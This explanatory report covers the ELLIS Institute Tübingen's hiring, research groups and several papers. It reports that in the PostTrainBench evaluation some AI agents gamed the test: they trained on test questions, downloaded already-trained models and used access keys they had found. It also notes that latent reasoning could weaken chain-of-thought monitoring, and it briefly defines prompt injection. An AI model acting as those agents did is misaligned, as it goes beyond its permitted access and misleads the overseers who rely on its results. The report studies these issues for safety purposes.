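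A stricter test would leave out everyone with an earlier connection to Tübingen. Dax did his doctorate under Schölkopf, and Andriushchenko did part of his master's degree at the university. Without them and Hutter, six of the 13 were new to both the town and the state: Orvieto, Geiping, Abebe, Rusch, Liu and Abdelnabi. Four of these six also got other posts that might have been enough on their own to attract them: Abebe a university chair, and Rusch, Liu and Abdelnabi posts at MPI-IS.

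The other seven hires also fit the institute's aim. Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead* described that aim in 2022 as to "attract and retain" the best researchers, and the open letter of 2018 was mostly about people leaving. If Brendel or Macke would otherwise have left, keeping them was worth as much to the region as hiring an equally good researcher from Boston. Bringing back Andriushchenko, who had moved to Lausanne, also reversed a small part of the loss.

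The managing director, Tobias Leismann, made this argument about Macke in the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's announcement, calling "retaining him in Tübingen" a significant achievement. That implies that Macke could have gone elsewhere, although the announcement doesn't mention a rival offer. Almost any local appointment can be counted as a success at retention. To check, one would need to know who had an offer from another employer and would have accepted it. Without that information, the appointments from abroad are much better evidence, because those people did move.

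There is some evidence that the institute can compete with companies for researchers. Abdelnabi came from Microsoft and Chitta from NVIDIA. Two people out of 13 is not many, but the founders of ELLIS had mostly seen researchers leave for companies.

Mendler-Dünner's departure for a professorship in Switzerland shows how the aims of ELLIS and of Baden-Württemberg can differ. The institute presents her move as a success because it wanted to keep top researchers in Europe. This is reasonable for ELLIS, especially since Schölkopf had wanted the institute to connect Tübingen with Zurich. Tübingen has gained from that connection too, because Orvieto, Rusch and Dax had all studied or worked at ETH Zurich. But Baden-Württemberg helped pay for an institute in its own state, and she no longer works there.

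The institute has not published how many people apply or how many decline an offer. The closest thing to a list of candidates is the programme of its yearly symposium. The institute's *ELLIS Institute Scientific Symposium* lists seven speakers for March 2024, of whom Liu, Rusch and Abebe later joined. Of the 13 speakers in its *ELLIS Institute Scientific Symposium 2025* (2025), Dax, Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi joined. Six people spoke on 2 March 2026, and so far only Chitta has joined. Hutter and Macke are not on any of these programmes, so the institute may have approached them directly.

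That makes seven appointments from 26 talks. At least three of the 19 speakers who didn't join had done research at MPI-IS, so a local connection didn't guarantee a post. Some of the 19 were probably rejected, some may have turned the institute down for a better offer, and a few may never have been candidates. If many turned it down, the packages were less competitive than the institute believed.

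## What the first groups worked on, and the growth of safety research

In October 2023, one of the institute's four research groups had "safety" in its name. By October 2025, three of eleven had "safety" or "safe" in theirs, so the share stayed at about a quarter. The bigger change was that two groups now made safety their main subject, whereas the original one combined it with another subject.

### The safety groups and their neighbours

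Jonas Geiping's group, the original one, works on both safety and efficiency, meaning getting more out of a given amount of computing. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen describes its aim as investigating "the feasibility of technical solutions" to safety and security in machine learning, which leaves open the possibility that some will not work.

Maksym Andriushchenko's AI Safety and Alignment group, which started in September 2025, works mainly on AI agents. These are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks on their own, for example by writing and running code. Alignment means getting such a system to pursue the goals people intend. According to the Tübingen AI Center, the group also wants to test leading models rigorously and inform the public about their risks and abilities. Before starting the group, Andriushchenko had worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK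 AI Safety Institute.

Sahar Abdelnabi, who arrived a month later, comes from computer security. One of her papers was the first to identify indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content such as a web page, and an AI system that reads the content follows them. Her group, COMPASS, studies agents that cooperate with people and other agents, where problems can arise that researchers would miss by testing one model at a time.

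The groups' work overlaps, and in April 2026 Geiping and Andriushchenko published a joint blog post about AI systems that cheat. Counting by group name leaves out some related work. Celestine Mendler-Dünner's Algorithms and Society group built tools for responsible and reliable machine learning, and Wieland Brendel's group tries to make machine vision as robust as human sight. Including these two would bring the October 2025 count to five of eleven groups.

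Most of the other groups work on how to build better models. Antonio Orvieto studies how a neural network's design interacts with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training. Frank Hutter works on AutoML, which automates choices that engineers otherwise make by hand. T. Konstantin Rusch and Shiwei Liu are interested in models that need fewer resources. Maximilian Dax applies machine learning to the sciences. Rediet Abebe leads a group on AI and mechanisms, and wrote with Mendler-Dünner about how AI predictions influence public opinion.

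Four papers from 2024 to 2026 illustrate this range. Each has at least one author who lists the institute as an affiliation.

### How far a search engine can steer its users

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and shown its own in eye-catching boxes. The case depended partly on how many clicks such changes redirect. Outsiders could not easily measure this, because only Google controls its ranking. Google disputed the Commission's analysis, but the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

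Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, avoided the problem by using a browser extension that rearranged the results on the user's own screen. Each time one of 85 volunteers searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it picked an arrangement at random. One arrangement left the page unchanged. Others swapped two of the top three results, hid the advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. Because the choice was random, the researchers could attribute differences in clicks to the arrangement.

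They wanted to estimate "performative power", a concept that Mendler-Dünner and Hardt had helped to define in 2022. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by acting differently:

PP = maximum over *a* of (1/|*Q*|) Σ E|*z*₀(*q*) − *z*ₐ(*q*)|

Here *Q* is the set of searches and *q* is one of them. *z*₀(*q*) is 1 if the user clicks a particular result under the normal arrangement and 0 otherwise, and *z*ₐ(*q*) is the same for an alternative arrangement *a*. E denotes the expected value. The extension made only a few modest changes, and Google could rearrange the page much more drastically, so the experiment gives a minimum for Google's power.

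Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded almost 57,000 clicks, of which the team could use 45,625. Users clicked Google's top result 43 per cent of the time in its usual place, but only 24 per cent when it was one place lower. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the combination of boxes, advertisements and a drop of one place reduced clicks on the top result by 66 per cent.

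The basic result is convincing, partly because the Commission had found an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places. The 66 per cent figure is less certain because shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2 per cent of the data, which would leave roughly 200 to 260 clicks for each arrangement if the extension used them equally often. The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, not a random sample of internet users, and the results for Microsoft's Bing come from only about 600 searches.

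To connect the clicks to the competition case, the team imagined a shopping site that gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, and 70 per cent of those while it ranks first or second. In that case, Google could redirect about 30 per cent of the site's traffic. This estimate relies on the uncertain 66 per cent figure, so it is better read as a demonstration of the method than as a finding about any real company.

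### A model that reasons without writing

Most language models that reason do so by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that can instead do more computation before it writes each word.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, normally once for each word it produces. Geiping's model has two opening layers, a middle block of four layers that can run many times, and two closing layers that predict the next word. The block starts from random numbers, *s*₀, and each repetition calculates

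*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

where *R* is the block, *e* is the text as the opening layers have encoded it, and *s*ᵢ₋₁ is the result of the previous repetition. In other words, the block keeps revising its last result while going back to the text. With 32 repetitions, the eight layers do the work of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. During training the researchers varied the number of repetitions at random, so that users could later choose how much computing to spend on a question.

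The finished model had 3.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on about 800 billion words and word fragments. It solved none of a set of school maths problems with one pass through the block, but 35 to 42 per cent with 32 passes, depending on how strictly the researchers judged the format of the answers. Easier tasks needed fewer passes, and eight were nearly enough on a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage.

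The score of zero with a single pass exaggerates the benefit of repetition, because the researchers had trained the model to rely on it. For a fairer comparison, they trained a second model of the same design that always ran the block once. After training on 180 billion words and word fragments, the second model solved about 2 per cent of the maths problems and the repeating model solved 9 per cent. But the repeating model had used far more computing by then, and over its whole training it needed nearly as much as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The experiment shows that repetition can improve a small model's performance, but not that it saves computing.

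Schölkopf had found computing power lacking at home. Geiping's team got it from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where they used 4,096 processors at a time. Even so, they could do only one full training run, after two failed attempts, and had no time to test their mix of training data. OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on much more data, solved 62 to 66 per cent of the same maths problems.

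*LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a later paper on this kind of design, points out that every extra pass also makes the model slower when people use it and, in standard implementations, takes more memory. Geiping and colleagues had partly addressed the memory problem. Their model could keep overwriting a small, fixed amount of memory without doing worse on a test of conversation.

The drawback for safety is that more of the reasoning in Geiping's model can happen in lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. When a model writes out its steps in ordinary language, a person or another program can check them for signs that it is about to do something it shouldn't, although the steps are not a complete record of what the model computes. The team counted it as an advantage that their model might capture reasoning "not easily represented in words".

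The researchers found that some of the model's internal values moved in circles when it handled numerical questions. When they gave it an unsafe question, the values for the most important words took longest to settle. These patterns are much harder to interpret than a sentence. A model of this kind can also write out its reasoning, so the design does not rule out monitoring. But Geiping's group works on both safety and efficiency, which may conflict here.

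### Neutron stars in one second

Neutron stars are the extremely dense remains of dead stars. When two merge, they send out light and gravitational waves, which are ripples in space that detectors on Earth can pick up. Astronomers need to know quickly where to point their telescopes to see the light. In 2017 they found the light from one merger 11 hours after the waves arrived. Fast programs could estimate the position within seconds, but they took shortcuts that made the estimate less precise. A full analysis took about 20 minutes to two hours.

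Dax, Green and colleagues cut the full analysis to about one second in *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning*, published in *Nature* in March 2025. They simulated 30 million signals from mergers with known properties and trained a neural network to infer 17 properties from a signal, including the stars' masses, distance and position in the sky.

The main difficulty was that the signals last for hundreds of seconds and contain too much data for a network to handle directly. A signal's frequency rises as the stars spiral together, at a rate that depends mainly on a combination of their masses known as the chirp mass. Once the program has a rough value for the chirp mass, it can remove the predictable part of the signal and compress the rest about a hundredfold. Each rough value works for only a narrow range of mergers, so the team trained a single network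 to adapt to whichever value it receives.

The program then corrects the network's answers. For each set of properties θ that the network proposes for the data *d*, it calculates a weight:

*w* = *p*(*d*|θ) *p*(θ) / *q*(θ|*d*)

The method weights each proposal by how plausible it is under the physical model, divided by how likely the network was to make it. Proposals that the network makes too often therefore count for less. This makes the method more trustworthy than a network alone, and researchers can tell that something has gone wrong when few of the proposals are useful.

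The new method typically reduced the area of sky that astronomers would have to search by about 30 per cent compared with BAYESTAR, a standard fast program. It can also estimate the position before the stars merge. Training took five to seven days on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, whereas Geiping used 4,096 processors. This suggests that academic researchers can still do leading work where scientific knowledge can replace some of the computing.

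The team tested the method on the only two real neutron-star mergers that detectors had found, and used simulations for the other tests. The method assumes that detector noise is steady and follows a normal distribution, which is not always true. A loud burst of interference overlapped with the 2017 signal, which may be why the true position lay near the edge of the area that the network estimated before the merger. Preparing a noise estimate can also add to the one second. Astronomers would still rely on other programs to detect mergers, because the team had not checked on a large scale how often its own would raise a false alarm.

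### Can AI agents train other models?

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Andriushchenko's group and its partners, measured how well AI agents could do post-training. After its basic training, a language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples and feedback. If agents could do this work, they would be automating part of AI research, and AI might then improve faster than people could check it.

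Each agent received a small base model, a test on which to raise the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one H100. It got no starter code, training data or human help. Four base models and seven tests made 28 tasks, covering mathematics, science, coding, software tool use, creative writing and health advice. The rules barred agents from training on the test questions or submitting a different model. A language model checked for cheating, and any agent it caught received only the base model's score.

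The overall score is a weighted average. For each test the weight is proportional to 1 / (official score − base score), where the official score belongs to the versions that the models' developers had post-trained themselves. Tests on which even the developers had made little progress therefore count for more. These were the main results in March 2026:

| Model or agent | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|
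| Developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 |
| Base models, with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Base models, without examples | 7.5 |

The best agent tripled the base models' score. However, the base models reached 18.1 per cent without further training when researchers showed them a few examples, so part of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models how to format their answers. Agents still improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored only 9.9 per cent.

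One agent raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 to 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. However, Google had prepared its version for many uses, while the agent had worked only on this test.

Some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions, downloading models others had already post-trained, or generating data without permission using access keys they had found. For a safety group, these violations arguably matter more than the scores, because they happened during ordinary engineering work and a more capable agent might hide them better.

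The paper's latest scores are from March, and much stronger agents have come out since. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, compared agents including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 28 tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI also follows the test's public leaderboard on a page called *PostTrainBench*.

Other researchers are now trying to raise the scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that do this by organising the agent's work better, and presents a way to generate practice tasks that teach models to do post-training themselves. Rank and colleagues hoped the test would help to track the automation of AI research and study the risks, but a safety group's test has also given people a clear target for building the ability being monitored. Publishing it still seems reasonable, since AI companies have strong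 reasons to automate this work anyway and outsiders would otherwise know less about their progress.

### Who gets the credit

It is hard to tell how much of this research is due to the institute. The institute says almost all of its PIs have a second affiliation at MPI-IS or the Tübingen AI Center, so two or three organisations can claim the same paper. For example, both the institute and MPI-IS list the search-engine study by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues among their publications. That study does have a direct link to the institute's main funder, the Hector Foundation, which Mendler-Dünner thanks for financial support.

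Geiping was the only one of his paper's nine authors who worked in Tübingen. Six were at the University of Maryland, where he had been a postdoc, and two were at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. PostTrainBench is more clearly the product of a new group. It appeared six months after Andriushchenko started, and both he and Rank, its first author, list the institute as their first affiliation. But the other five authors came from the University of Tübingen and the company Thoughtful Lab.

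The neutron-star paper, the most awkward case, appeared in *Nature* six months before Dax started as a PI. He was already a postdoc at the institute by then, but the earlier version, *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2024), lists him only at MPI-IS. It gives the institute as an affiliation for two co-authors, Jonas Wildberger and Schölkopf. The institute can fairly claim a share of the work, but the paper isn't evidence of what its PI posts have achieved, although it helps to explain why the institute gave Dax one.

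The same caution applies to paper counts. In November 2026 the ELLIS Institute Tübingen announced that its researchers were presenting 48 papers at that year's NeurIPS conference, including two selected for talks, and helping to organise three workshops. That is about four papers for each PI, a lot for such a young institute. But MPI-IS and the university could probably count many of the same papers, and some of the work would have happened without the institute. Macke, for example, had a large research group in Tübingen before he joined.

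### Companies and partner laboratories

The institute's researchers had also begun to turn their work into products. In February 2025 the institute announced that Polybot, a start-up connected with Brendel's research, had received an order for harvesting robots that use AI. It called this a milestone for itself and the Tübingen AI Center.

Brendel's next company, Ontic Labs, also works on AI for machines that act in the physical world. It received €3 million from SPRIND through a competition in which the agency chose ten start-ups from across Europe.

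The non-profit laboratory KE:SAI is a partnership between the institute and Kyutai, a Paris laboratory that publishes its research openly. According to the University of Tübingen's *Franco-German Partnership for Open Science in Physical AI* (2026), Kyutai provides the initial funding. The Tübingen professor Andreas Geiger runs KE:SAI, and Kashyap Chitta is in charge of technology. They plan to start with self-driving software that anyone can use and modify, and hope to move on to robots for manufacturing and healthcare. Of the institute's 2025 and 2026 ventures, only Andriushchenko's Exponential Security Labs came out of a safety group.
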